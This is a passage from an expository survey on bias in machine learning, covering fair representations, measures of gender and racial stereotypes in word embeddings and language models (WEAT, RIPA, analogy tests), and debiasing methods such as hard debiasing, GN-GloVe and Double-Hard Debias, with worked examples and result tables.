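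A designer who knows the distribution of the people in a later task can still guarantee demographic parity, and one who also has that task's labels can aim for equalized odds. A representation can also reduce unfairness in new tasks without guaranteeing fairness, as in the ten health tasks, whose patients all came from the same dataset. *Fair Representation* (2021) offers approximate guarantees for unknown tasks. Its method can satisfy seven measures of group fairness exactly, but only when the measures don't conflict. Anyone who reuses a representation for a new population or label therefore needs to measure fairness again.

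### Removing differences between group averages

Some newer methods calculate the difference between groups directly, without an adversary. *KINDER* (Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) inserts a step between the encoder and the predictor. This step first converts the encoder's vector into a longer list of numbers, each the cosine of a randomly weighted sum of the vector's entries. This lets a linear operation on the list remove some nonlinear patterns from the original vector.

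KINDER then keeps a running average of the lists in each group, finds the directions in which these averages differ, and removes those directions from everyone's list. For example, if women's average is (3, 1) and men's is (1, 1), the groups differ only in the first number, so the method sets that number to zero for everyone. It needs the protected attribute to calculate the averages, but not to process new people. This projection resembles closed-form linear erasure, which also removes selected directions from a finished embedding. But KINDER can also run during training, so the encoder and predictor can adapt to the loss of information.

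The basic method equalises only the averages of these lists. As in the example of the two prototypes, groups with equal averages can still have different distributions. Extended versions also compare how the numbers vary together within each group. Mogharabin and colleagues prove full independence only under further assumptions, such as that the chosen statistics can capture every relevant difference between the groups.

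On the biographies dataset, with embeddings from the language model BERT, KINDER raised the accuracy of occupation predictions from 80.9% to 81.9%. In the occupation with the largest gap between men's and women's true-positive rates, that gap fell from 47.3 to 41.5 points. The root-mean-square gap across all occupations fell from 16.2 to 15.2 points, but a linear erasure method reduced it further, to 14.5.

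The advantage of adapting during training was clearest on hospital records from the MIMIC-IV database. Training KINDER together with the rest of the model kept accuracy at about 92% and reduced the racial gap from 23.2 to 15.4 points. When a linear classifier replaced the model's own predictor, accuracy was only 80.6% and the racial gap was 22.5 points. In a separate regression task on the same database, KINDER reduced one model's average error from 2.59 to 2.52, but the average error rose from 5.55 to 7.01 for the worst-served group defined by a combination of protected attributes.

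## Measuring stereotypes in word embeddings

A classifier needs numbers as input, so a developer first has to convert words into numbers. One way is to look up each word's vector, a list of perhaps 300 numbers, in a word embedding that someone else has trained on a huge collection of text. Any associations with gender or race in the vectors then become part of the new classifier's input. This is how "she" influenced De-Arteaga and colleagues' network even though they had deleted the word from its training biographies.

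### How text becomes vectors

Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, describe the skip-gram method behind the word2vec software. It trains each word's vector to predict the words that appear near it. Every word has one vector v for its role as the central word and another, v′, for its role as a neighbour. The estimated probability of finding word o near word w is

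P(o | w) = exp(v′_o · v_w) / Σ_u exp(v′_u · v_w),

where the dot product multiplies matching entries and adds the results. The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, which makes it slow to compute. Mikolov and colleagues therefore use negative sampling, which trains the model to distinguish each real neighbour from a few randomly drawn words. "Nurse" and "midwife" end up with similar vectors if similar words surround them, even if the two never appear together.

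Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, start from a table of counts, in which X_ij is the number of times word j occurs near word i. They choose the vectors to satisfy

w_i · w̃_j + b_i + b̃_j ≈ log X_ij

as closely as possible, where w̃_j is word j's vector as a neighbour and each b is an adjustment for one word. In their corpus, "solid" is 8.9 times as likely to occur near "ice" as near "steam", "gas" is about 12 times as likely near "steam", and "fashion" is about equally likely near either. The equation stores such ratios in the difference between the vectors for "ice" and "steam". In the same way, the difference between the vectors for "she" and "he" reflects which words occur more often near one pronoun than the other.

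The usual measure of how close two words are is cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

The cosine similarity of two vectors u and v is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Dividing by the lengths ‖u‖ and ‖v‖ makes it depend only on their directions.

A program can also use differences between vectors to solve analogies. To complete "Spain is to Madrid as France is to …", it calculates Madrid − Spain + France, looks for the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the result, and finds "Paris". *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) takes its title from the answer this arithmetic gave with a word2vec embedding trained on Google News.

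"Man Is to Computer Programmer as Woman Is to Homemaker?" illustrates the possible harm with a hypothetical search engine that uses an embedding to find a computer science student's web page. If two pages differ only in the names John and Mary, and the embedding places computer science terms closer to male names than to female names, the engine could rank John's page higher.

### Finding the gender direction

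A single pair of words is an unreliable guide to gender. "Man", for example, can also mean humanity, or serve as a verb. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore combined ten pairs: she–he, her–his, woman–man, Mary–John, herself–himself, daughter–son, mother–father, gal–guy, girl–boy and female–male. Subtracting the second vector in each pair from the first gives ten difference vectors d₁, …, d₁₀. Their first principal component is the vector g of length 1 that maximises

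Σ (d_i · g)².

Suppose there were only two pairs, with differences (2, 1) and (2, −1). Their first coordinates are the same and their second coordinates cancel, so g is (1, 0). In the real embedding, the first component explained most of the variation among the ten differences, and far more than any other component. Bolukbasi and colleagues took it as the gender direction.

They also asked crowd workers in the United States for words gendered by definition, such as "waitress", and by stereotype, such as "sewing". Whether a word was closer to "she" or "he" matched its expected gender for 92% of the definitional words and 89% of the stereotypical ones. Both kinds of gender association thus lie along much the same direction in the embedding, so a method that removes gender from "nurse" has to avoid also removing it from "queen".

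The occupations closest to "she" were homemaker, nurse and receptionist, and those closest to "he" were maestro, skipper and protege. Occupations' positions between the two pronouns correlated at 0.51 with the crowd's ratings of how stereotyped they were. The positions also correlated at 0.81 with those in a GloVe embedding trained on web pages, so the pattern was not peculiar to Google News or word2vec.

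### Direct and indirect bias

Direct bias measures how far words that should be neutral lie along the gender direction. For a set N of such words,

DirectBias_c = (1/|N|) Σ |cos(w, g)|^c.

With c = 1, direct bias is the average absolute value of the cosine. A value of c near 0 is much stricter because it counts a slight lean almost as heavily as a strong one. Bolukbasi and colleagues found a direct bias of 0.08 for 327 occupations with c = 1. A random direction in 300 dimensions would give about 0.05, so the average occupation leans only modestly. But an average can hide large values for individual words, and because the formula ignores signs, it does not show which gender a word leans towards.

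Indirect bias concerns two neutral words that are similar partly because both lean towards the same gender. To measure it, Bolukbasi and colleagues remove the part of each vector that lies along g, which leaves w⊥ and v⊥, and compare the similarity before and after. For vectors of length 1, the share of the similarity due to gender is

β(w, v) = [w · v − cos(w⊥, v⊥)] / (w · v).

Suppose two words each have a component of 0.6 along g, and the cosine between their remaining parts is 0.15. Their original similarity is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.456, so β = (0.456 − 0.15)/0.456 = 67%.

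Bolukbasi and colleagues found the same percentage for "receptionist" and "softball". "Receptionist" was among the five occupations furthest towards "softball" on the line between "softball" and "football". So was "pitcher", but its β was −1%, as expected for a word from the sport. A classifier could therefore associate softball with receptionists even if a developer deleted every explicitly gendered word. The measure captures only gender information that lies along g.

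### The Word Embedding Association Test

Psychologists use the Implicit Association Test to measure how much faster people sort words when, for example, flowers share a response key with pleasant words rather than unpleasant ones. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) adapted the test to word embeddings in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, replacing reaction time with cosine similarity. *Science* published the work in 2017 as *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*.

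Their Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) compares two equally large sets of target words, X and Y, with two sets of attribute words, A and B. The association of a single word w is

s(w, A, B) = mean cos(w, a) over A − mean cos(w, b) over B.

The effect size is the difference between the average associations of the two target sets, divided by the standard deviation across all target words:

d = [mean s(x, A, B) over X − mean s(y, A, B) over Y] / standard deviation of s over X and Y.

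It can be at most 2. In this invented example, X contains two technical occupations and Y two caring or teaching ones.

| Word | Set | Mean cosine with male words | Mean cosine with female words | Association s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| engineer | X | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| scientist | X | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| teacher | Y | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| nurse | Y | 0.15 | 0.45 | −0.30 |

The averages are 0.10 for X and −0.10 for Y, and the standard deviation is 0.224, so d = 0.20/0.224 = 0.89. Psychologists conventionally call anything above 0.8 large.

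A permutation test then estimates how likely such a difference is to arise by chance. It divides the target words between X and Y in every possible way and counts how often the difference exceeds the original one. Four words allow six divisions. One of them, with engineer and teacher in X, gives a larger difference, so the p-value is 1/6, or 0.17. The effect is large but could easily be due to chance. With eight words in each set there are 12,870 divisions, so the result can be much more convincing.

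Caliskan-Islam and colleagues took their word lists from earlier psychological studies and tested a GloVe embedding trained on 840 billion words of web text.

| Association tested | Effect size |
|---|---|
| Flowers with pleasant words, insects with unpleasant ones | 1.50 |
| European American names with pleasant words, African American names with unpleasant ones | 1.41 |
| Male names with career, female names with family | 1.81 |
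| Male words with mathematics, female words with arts | 1.06 |
| Male words with science, female words with arts | 1.24 |

A word2vec embedding trained on Google News also gave large, statistically significant effects in every test. These numbers cannot show whether an embedding is more biased than people are, because the human test measures variation among people or trials, whereas WEAT measures variation among words.

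Some associations match real differences. In a related test of 50 occupations, the strength of a word's association with women correlated at 0.90 with women's share of that occupation in 2015 US labour statistics. An embedding can therefore reflect facts about employment as well as prejudice, and the score alone doesn't show whether an association reflects one or both. Even an accurate association can cause errors in a classifier that assesses individuals. For example, the classifier could give a man a lower score for a nursing job because most nurses are women, although that doesn't make him a worse nurse.

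### Why analogies are weak evidence

Analogies such as "man is to doctor as woman is to nurse" made the problem famous, but Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2020), in *Fair Is Better than Sensational*, point out that the standard programs cannot return a word from the question, which rules out "doctor", the obvious unbiased answer. When they removed this restriction, the usual arithmetic returned "doctor" for both "woman" and "she", and "computer programmer" instead of "homemaker".

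These answers don't show that the embedding is unbiased either. Without the restriction, accuracy on a standard set of analogies fell from 71% to 21%, mostly because the program repeated a word from the question. For instance, it would complete "man is to king as woman is to" with "king".

Bolukbasi and colleagues also used a procedure that takes only "she" and "he" and generates pairs of words whose difference points in a similar direction, so nobody has to choose "doctor" in advance. Ten crowd workers rated each of 150 pairs, and 29 pairs reflected a gender stereotype according to at least half of their raters. Results can still depend on other settings, such as vocabulary size. When Nissim and colleagues adapted the formula to complete "man is to doctor as woman is to …", the answer was "nurse" with the 10,000 most frequent words, "midwife" with 50,000 and "gynecologist" with 100,000.

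Researchers can also read their expectations into the results. Manzini and colleagues titled a 2019 paper *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police*. According to Nissim and colleagues, Manzini's team had accidentally reversed the query, and the program had in fact linked "Caucasian" with "criminal" and "black" with "police". The team corrected the error in later versions. Nissim and colleagues accept that embeddings contain human biases but doubt that analogies measure them accurately.

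### The relational inner product

*Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) shows that if each target set contains only one word, WEAT's effect size is always 2 or −2, however small the underlying difference. This is because WEAT divides the difference between the two words' scores by their standard deviation, which for two numbers is half the difference. The direction can also depend on the attribute words. "Door" is more male than "curtain" when they are "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when they are "man" and "woman". Caliskan-Islam and colleagues' longer, ready-made lists are less open to such manipulation, but their scores still depend on the words chosen.

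Word frequency can also distort the scores, because frequent words tend to have longer vectors and cosine similarity divides by length. Suppose the vector for "door" has length 1 and its dot product with each of two attribute vectors is 1, but the attribute vectors have lengths 2 and 2.5. The cosines are 0.5 and 0.4, so "door" appears biased towards the rarer word. The problem is small for pairs such as "man" and "woman", which are about equally common, but may be larger for lists of pleasant and unpleasant words.

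Ethayarajh and colleagues propose the relational inner product association (RIPA) instead. It is simply w · b, where b is a direction of length 1 that they find from word pairs in the same way as the gender direction. For one pair (x, y) and a skip-gram embedding that reproduces the statistics of its training text perfectly,

RIPA = K × log [P(w | x) / P(w | y)],

where K is a constant for that pair. The choice of pair makes little difference as long as the pairs have roughly the same difference vector. The formula also predicts how gendered a word should be from the text alone, which Ethayarajh and colleagues compared with its actual RIPA in an embedding trained on Wikipedia. Negative values are female.

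| Word or group | Predicted from the text | In the embedding |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | −0.190 | −1.047 |
| doctor | −0.135 | −0.059 |
| king | 0.058 | 0.200 |
| Average size, 68 words from stereotyped analogies | 0.253 | 0.450 |
| Average size, 200 neutral words | 0.125 | 0.119 |

Training left neutral words about as gendered as before but amplified the stereotypes. Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute this to shared contexts, which can draw "nurse" closer to "woman" than their direct co-occurrence would justify. The exact amounts are uncertain because the prediction relies on estimated constants. The table also shows another problem with analogies, which is that "man is to doctor as woman is to nurse" could hold even though "doctor" leans slightly female here, because "nurse" leans much further.

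RIPA has no significance test. Whether an association arose by chance depends on how often the words occurred together in the training text, and this can't be determined from the vectors alone.

### Association tests on language models

WEAT still works on newer embedding models, which turn whole texts into vectors. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) applied it to Gemma-embedding and Qwen3-embedding, using 20 job postings in "agentic" language and 20 in "communal" language. The agentic postings were relatively closer to male terms and the communal ones to female terms. The study's chat models were different from these embedding models, so this is only indirect evidence about what causes the chat models' behaviour. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) proposes rescaling the vectors before running the test, to correct for embeddings being spread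 unevenly across directions.

Researchers can also test a chat model through its answers, without access to its vectors. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024) introduced a test in which a model receives a list of career and family words and writes a name such as "Ben" or "Julia" next to each. The score is the share of career words paired with the man's name plus the share of family words paired with the woman's, minus 1. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no stereotype. The study tested 21 stereotypes across race, gender, religion and health, and found significant bias on 15.

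Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the test on those 15 stereotypes, with and without step-by-step reasoning before the answer.

| Models | Average score without reasoning | Average score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
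| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The averages probably overstate bias in general, because Apsel and Jones chose stereotypes that had already shown bias. The OpenAI comparison involves two different models, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference. The Claude comparison is cleaner because only the reasoning setting changed. Reasoning does not seem to suppress learned associations in general, since it did not reduce those unrelated to social groups, such as the association between "cause" and unpleasant things.

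Asking a model directly can miss these associations. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Grok 3, in English and Spanish. The models showed no bias when asked explicitly, but in most categories they paired negative words with "transgender" and positive ones with "cisgender".

Other tests give lower scores. Cohen and Kincaid (2026), in *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models*, asked models to sort words into "male + career" or "female + family", and then into the reverse pairings. Claude Sonnet 4 sorted words correctly 8.6 percentage points less often when the pairings went against the stereotype, or about seven of the 80 words. The difference was 1.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-5 showed no detectable effect. But every word in this task has a correct category,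 so a model can succeed by following the rule even if it has learned the stereotype. In the name-pairing test, neither "Ben" nor "Julia" is the right answer for "salary", so learned associations can have more influence on the choice.

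## Removing the gender direction from word vectors

If gender lies mostly along one direction in an embedding, a developer can try to remove it by subtracting each vector's component along that direction. Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed this in the paper that introduced the gender direction, so that neutral words such as "nurse" would be no closer to "she" than to "he". Their method needs no retraining, so it works on embeddings built by others.

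### Hard debiasing

The strict version of the method, hard debiasing, first identifies the directions to remove. It starts from defining sets D₁, …, D_n, groups of words that differ mainly in gender, such as {she, he}. With μ_i as the average vector of set D_i, the algorithm calculates

C = Σ_i Σ_{w in D_i} (w − μ_i)ᵀ(w − μ_i) / |D_i|

and takes the first k principal components, which span the bias subspace B. For pairs of words and k = 1, this gives the gender direction g described in the previous section. The general form also allows sets of three or more words, which race and religion require.

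The next step, neutralize, applies to every word that should have no gender. It removes the part of the vector that lies in B and rescales the rest to length 1:

w′ = (w − w_B) / ‖w − w_B‖, where w_B = (w · g) g if B is a single direction.

The last step, equalize, applies to pairs such as "she" and "he". If μ is the average of the pair, μ_B is the part of μ in B and ν = μ − μ_B, the new vectors are

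w′ = ν + √(1 − ‖ν‖²) × (w_B − μ_B) / ‖w_B − μ_B‖.

Both words get the same component ν outside the subspace, and the second term places them at equal distances on either side of it.

In the following two-dimensional example, the first coordinate is the gender direction, with female positive, and the second stands for everything else.

| | she | he | nurse | nurse · she | nurse · he |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
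| Original | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 | 0.28 |
| After neutralize | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1) | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| After equalize | (0.71, 0.70) | (−0.71, 0.70) | (0, 1) | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Neutralizing sets the first coordinate of "nurse" to zero, and rescaling turns (0, 0.8) into (0, 1). "Nurse" is now closer to "he", because "he" has the larger second coordinate. Equalizing corrects this by making any neutralized word equally close to both pronouns. Their average is (0.1, 0.7), so ν is (0, 0.7), and the pronouns move to 0.71 and −0.71 on the gender axis.

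The formula subtracts μ_B because both words of a pair can lean toward the same gender. In the Google News embedding, "male" and "female" both lean female, perhaps because of phrases such as "male nurse". Without the subtraction, they would get identical vectors.

Equalizing also removes differences that have nothing to do with gender. For example, "grandfather" can be a verb, as in grandfathering a regulation (exempting existing cases from it), but "grandmother" can't be used this way, and a language model may need that distinction.

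### Soft debiasing

Soft debiasing trades some of the correction for a smaller change to the embedding. It looks for one matrix T to apply to all word vectors, and minimises

‖(TW)ᵀ(TW) − WᵀW‖² + λ ‖(TN)ᵀ(TB)‖².

W contains all the word vectors and N only the neutral ones. The first term penalises changes in the dot products between words, and the second penalises any gender component left in the neutral words. Bolukbasi and colleagues set λ to 0.2. With a very large λ, neutral words would lose their whole gender component, as in hard debiasing.

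Suppose T halves the first coordinate in the example. After rescaling, the gender component of "nurse" falls from 0.6 to 0.35, but that of "she" also falls, from 0.8 to 0.55. A single matrix cannot change "nurse" and "she" differently when they point in similar directions.

### From 218 gendered words to 6,449

Hard debiasing requires a list of words to leave unchanged. Gendered words are much rarer than neutral ones, so Bolukbasi and colleagues listed the gendered words and treated the rest as neutral. They searched 26,377 common words for dictionary definitions that contained terms such as "female" or "brother". They then checked the results by hand, because some words, such as "mating", have "male and female" in their definition but are not specific to either sex. This left 218 words.

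To cover the full vocabulary of three million words, they trained a linear support vector machine, which separates two classes with a flat boundary, on the common words. It labelled thousands of the remaining words as gendered, which brought the list to 6,449. In cross-validation, more than 99% of its labels were correct, but its F1 score was only 0.63. Fewer than 1% of the common words are gendered, so labelling every word neutral would also have been correct more than 99% of the time.

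### First results

The main test repeated the she–he analogy procedure from the previous section. Crowd workers judged 19% of the top 150 pairs to be stereotyped before hard debiasing and 6% after it. The debiased embedding completed "he is to doctor as she is to" with "physician" instead of "nurse", and it still matched ovarian cancer with prostate cancer. Soft debiasing removed fewer stereotypes.

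The vectors also performed about as well as before on three standard benchmarks. Two compare the similarity of word vectors with human ratings, and the third consists of analogies.

| | Similarity (RG) | Similarity (WS) | Analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.3 | 54.5 | 57.0 |
| Hard debiasing | 62.4 | 54.1 | 57.0 |
| Soft debiasing | 62.4 | 54.2 | 56.8 |

The results for indirect bias were less clear. Among the five occupations nearest the "softball" end of the softball–football line, "infielder" and "major leaguer" replaced "receptionist" and "waitress", but "bookkeeper" remained.

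Ethayarajh and colleagues object that generating new analogies does not test what happened to the old ones. They applied the method to an embedding trained on Wikipedia and counted how many strongly gendered analogies survived. With the extended word list, 80% of the biased analogies survived, but only 16.5% of the appropriate ones, such as king–queen, did. This is the reverse of the intended effect. They blame the list, which includes "wolf cub" and "au lait" but omits "godfather".

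Their alternative, which needs no such list, calculates one direction, b*, from pairs such as man–woman and another, b′, from stereotyped pairs such as doctor–midwife. It neutralizes a word only if |w · b*| < |w · b′|. This rule preserved 94.9% of the appropriate analogies and 36.7% of the biased ones. Because the rule is derived from stereotyped analogies, it may have an advantage in a test that counts them.

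### Projecting every word

Dev and Phillips (2019), in *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors*, avoid the list altogether by removing the gender component from every word, including "queen" and "he":

w′ = w − (w · g) g.

Removing the gender direction reduces a 300-dimensional embedding to 299 dimensions. Subtracting the average vector of ten common male names from that of ten common female names gives a direction close to the one from word pairs, with a cosine of 0.81 between them.

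One test ranks occupations by their similarity to the average of several male word vectors, does the same with several female words, and correlates the two rankings. The correlation was 0.80 in the original embedding, 0.92 after hard debiasing and 0.996 after projecting every word. But projection removes the main difference between the two averages, so a correlation near 1 is almost guaranteed. On the WEAT association of gender with career and family, projection did no better than hard debiasing. Both reduced the score from 1.62 to about 1.2, which is still large by the usual convention.

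Projection also lowered accuracy on one set of analogies from 62% to 57%. Because it treats all words alike, it loses the difference between "king" and "queen", though Dev and Phillips suggest that this may not matter in practice. Hard debiasing did considerably worse than projection on one of their similarity benchmarks, where its score fell from 0.64 to 0.54. Bolukbasi and colleagues found almost no such loss, possibly because the two papers give different formulas for the equalize step.

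### Confining gender to one coordinate

Removing gender everywhere can discard information that an application needs, for example in medicine. Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*, therefore train a new embedding, GN-GloVe, that stores gender in the last coordinate of each vector. A developer can keep this coordinate or drop it. Each vector has a part w⁽ᵃ⁾ that should be neutral and a single number w⁽ᵍ⁾ for gender. Training minimises

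J = J_G + 0.8 J_D + 0.8 J_E.

- J_G is the ordinary GloVe loss.
- J_D = −|Σ w⁽ᵍ⁾ over male words − Σ w⁽ᵍ⁾ over female words| rewards a large difference between male and female words in the last coordinate. The researchers keep coordinates between −1 and 1 so that this term cannot fall without limit.
- J_E = Σ (v_g · w⁽ᵃ⁾)² over neutral words penalises any gender in the other coordinates. The vector v_g is the average difference between male and female words there, and the algorithm recalculates it at the start of each pass through the data.

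GN-GloVe reduced the average size of occupations' gender component from 0.080 in ordinary GloVe to 0.052, compared with 0.019 after hard debiasing. It is also less convenient because it requires the original text and a complete training run. *Nurse is Closer to Woman than Surgeon?* (2020) points out that it cannot correct an existing embedding.

Kaneko and Bollegala (2019), in *Gender-preserving Debiasing for Pre-trained Word Embeddings*, combine the two aims. Their method works on a finished embedding and treats four kinds of word differently: feminine words, masculine words, neutral words and stereotyped words such as "nurse". An encoder E turns each vector into a new one, and a decoder D tries to recover the original. The loss is

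L = λ_f L_f + λ_m L_m + λ_g L_g + λ_r L_r.

L_f is a small network's error in recognising feminine words from their new vectors, and L_m is the same for masculine words, so minimising these terms preserves legitimate gender. L_g is the squared gender component of neutral and stereotyped words. L_r is the decoder's error, and minimising it preserves the rest of the meaning. Kaneko and Bollegala chose a weight of 1 for L_r and only 0.0001 for each of the others, so the new vectors stay very close to the originals.

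Both teams used a test called SemBias. Each question gives a program four pairs of words, and the program picks the pair whose difference is closest to the difference between "he" and "she". One pair differs in gender by definition (waiter–waitress), one reflects a stereotype (doctor–nurse) and two have nothing to do with gender (such as dog–cat). The last column covers 40 questions built from two definitional pairs that GN-GloVe had not used in training.

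| Embedding | Chose definition | Chose stereotype | Chose definition, new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 80.2% | 10.9% | 57.5% |
| Hard debiasing | 84.1% | 6.4% or 9.5% | 25% |
| Gender-preserving | 84.3% | 8.0% | 65% |
| GN-GloVe | 97.7% | 1.4% | 75% |
| GN-GloVe, then gender-preserving | 98.4% | 1.1% | 82.5% |

The two papers give different figures for how often hard debiasing led to the stereotyped pair, apparently because two columns are swapped in one of them. GN-GloVe's high score is unsurprising, since its training pushes male and female words apart. On the new pairs, hard debiasing did no better than guessing, perhaps because those words were not on its list, so it neutralized them. Two pairs are too few to show how well any of these methods generalizes.

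### When projection equals training on unbiased text

Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, projection has the same effect as training on a corpus without the bias. Their theorem covers skip-gram and GloVe, which both approximate a table M of statistics about how often words occur together. Here M = WCᵀ, where W contains the word vectors and C contains the context vectors.

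They call a word w unbiased with respect to a set S of pairs if M_{w,x} = M_{w,y} for every pair (x, y) in S. For example, "door" is unbiased with respect to man–woman if its entries for "man" and "woman" are equal. The theorem is that if B is the span of all the differences x − y, and the component in B is removed from the vector of every word outside S, then the table rebuilt from the new vectors is unbiased with respect to S.

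The proof is short. If x_c and y_c are the context vectors of x and y, the difference between a word's two entries is

M_{w,x} − M_{w,y} = w · (x_c − y_c) = λ w · (x − y).

The last step holds if each context vector equals its word vector times a constant λ. A projected vector is at right angles to x − y, so the difference is zero.

The result depends on several conditions:

- The embedding must reproduce M exactly, which a vector of 300 numbers per word cannot do for a real corpus.
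- Context vectors must be multiples of the word vectors.
- B must contain every difference between paired words. Ten pairs can require ten dimensions, whereas Bolukbasi and colleagues removed only the first principal component.
- Nobody may rescale the vectors to length 1 before the projection, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did, because length carries information about M.

The guarantee also covers only the pairs in S. Suppose S contains only the pair "woman" and "man", whose difference is (1, 0), and the difference between "policewoman" and "policeman" is (1, 0.5). Projection turns a word at (0.4, 0.6) into (0, 0.6). Its dot product with the first difference is now zero, but its dot product with the second is 0.3, so the word still has a larger dot product with "policewoman" than with "policeman".

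### What Gonen and Goldberg recovered

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested whether two debiasing methods, hard debiasing and GN-GloVe, left gender recoverable from the vectors of supposedly neutral words. They removed each method's list of gendered words from the vocabulary and measured how far each remaining word leaned towards "he" or "she" in the original embeddings. They then looked for traces of that lean in the debiased vectors.

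The first test used k-means, an algorithm that sorts vectors into groups by distance without using labels, to split the 500 most male and 500 most female words into two groups. Random grouping would match the words' original gender about half the time.

In the second test, Gonen and Goldberg counted the male-leaning words among each word's nearest neighbours and correlated this number with the word's original lean, both for the whole vocabulary and for occupations alone. "Nurse" was no longer closer to female words such as "she" than to male ones, but it was still near "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

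They also trained a support vector machine with a curved boundary to predict which gender each word was associated with before debiasing. They used 1,000 of the 5,000 most gendered words for training and the other 4,000 for testing.

| | Google News, original | After hard debiasing | GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering accuracy, 1,000 words | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Correlation with neighbours, all words | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
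| Correlation with neighbours, occupations | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |
| Classifier accuracy, 4,000 words | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |

Finally, they repeated three WEAT tests with male and female names. The associations of men with career, mathematics and science, and of women with family and the arts, remained statistically significant for both methods. The weakest was for science and arts after hard debiasing, with a p-value of 0.047.

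These percentages describe the most gendered words, and an average word would be harder to classify. Some of the recovered signal also reflects topic. The most female words included "petite", "bra" and "breastfeeding", and the most male included "rookie", "burly" and "training camp". An algorithm that separates clothing from sport will classify many of these words correctly, and removing that distinction would make the embedding much less useful.

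But topics can act as proxies for gender. Gonen and Goldberg worry mainly about a CV classifier trained on biased hiring decisions. It could learn to favour some words typical of men's CVs and then extend this preference to other such words, because their vectors are similar, without needing to compare any of them with "he" or "she".

### Why similar words stay together

The dot product of two vectors is the product of their gender components plus the dot product of everything else:

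u · v = (u · g)(v · g) + u⊥ · v⊥.

Projection removes only the first term, which is usually small. Suppose two words of length 1 have a similarity of 0.50 and both have a gender component of 0.3, far above the average of 0.08 that Bolukbasi and colleagues found for occupations. The first term is then 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. After projection and rescaling, the similarity is (0.50 − 0.09)/(1 − 0.09) = 0.45. The words are slightly less similar, but each will keep most of its neighbours.

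The other 299 dimensions can still reveal gender because words with similar gender associations often appear in similar contexts. "Nurse" and "receptionist" may both occur near words about caring, appointments and service. Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the gender direction measures a word's association with gender but does not determine it.

This is compatible with the theorem of Ethayarajh and colleagues, which concerns the entries in M for the chosen pairs. It shows that projection can equalise a word's entries for "she" and "he", but not that it can equalise how often men and women appear with words such as "caring" or "football". An embedding trained on text that was unbiased in this narrow sense could still put "nurse" near "receptionist". Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that using only a handful of pairs may explain why words still cluster by gender.

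### Removing word frequency first

In reply, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2020) argue in *Double-Hard Debias* that part of the problem is a badly estimated gender direction. Common and rare words occupy different regions of an embedding, so a difference in frequency between "boy" and "girl" can distort the difference between their vectors. When the researchers doubled the number of sentences containing "boy" and retrained GloVe, the length of the boy–girl difference changed by 5.8%, compared with 1.8% for man–woman.

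Double-Hard Debias therefore removes one more direction before hard debiasing. It first calculates the principal components of the embedding. For each component, it removes that component, applies hard debiasing, and clusters the 500 most male and 500 most female words. It keeps the version in which the clusters match gender least. The best component to remove was the second for GloVe and the eighth for word2vec.

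| Clustering accuracy, top 1,000 male and female words | GloVe | word2vec |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 99.3% |
| Hard debiasing | 68.1% | 79.8% |
| Double-Hard Debias | 59.5% | 56.7% |

In the same test, gender-preserving debiasing left the accuracy for GloVe at 100%, which fits the small weights that Kaneko and Bollegala gave their gender terms.

The improvement is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because the algorithm chose its extra direction by minimising this same score on many of the same words. Clustering is also a weaker test than a trained classifier. A score of 50% would mean that the clusters no longer matched gender, but k-means follows the largest differences between vectors and can miss smaller ones that still reveal gender. Double-Hard Debias barely improved on hard debiasing in the WEAT test for career and family, which the algorithm had not optimised. The score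 in GloVe was 1.81 originally, 1.55 after hard debiasing and 1.53 after Double-Hard Debias, and the association remained statistically significant.

Later methods remove many directions, choosing each by training a new classifier to find what gender information is left.

### Race, religion and non-binary gender

Racial stereotypes also appear in the Google News embedding. Bolukbasi and colleagues found "parliamentarian" and "lawyer" near the "whites" end of the line from "minorities" to "whites", and "butler" and "footballer" near the "minorities" end. But race and religion have more than two categories and few natural word pairs like she–he.

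Dev and Phillips instead calculated a direction from half of a set of European American and African American names, projected it out of every word vector, and tested the other half. The WEAT score for the names' association with pleasant and unpleasant words fell from 1.80 to 0.43. For Hispanic and European American names it fell from 1.46 to 0.48, and for names typical of young and old people from 0.92 to 0.70. Each direction is still based on only two groups, and the test does not show whether other words reveal the group through their neighbours.

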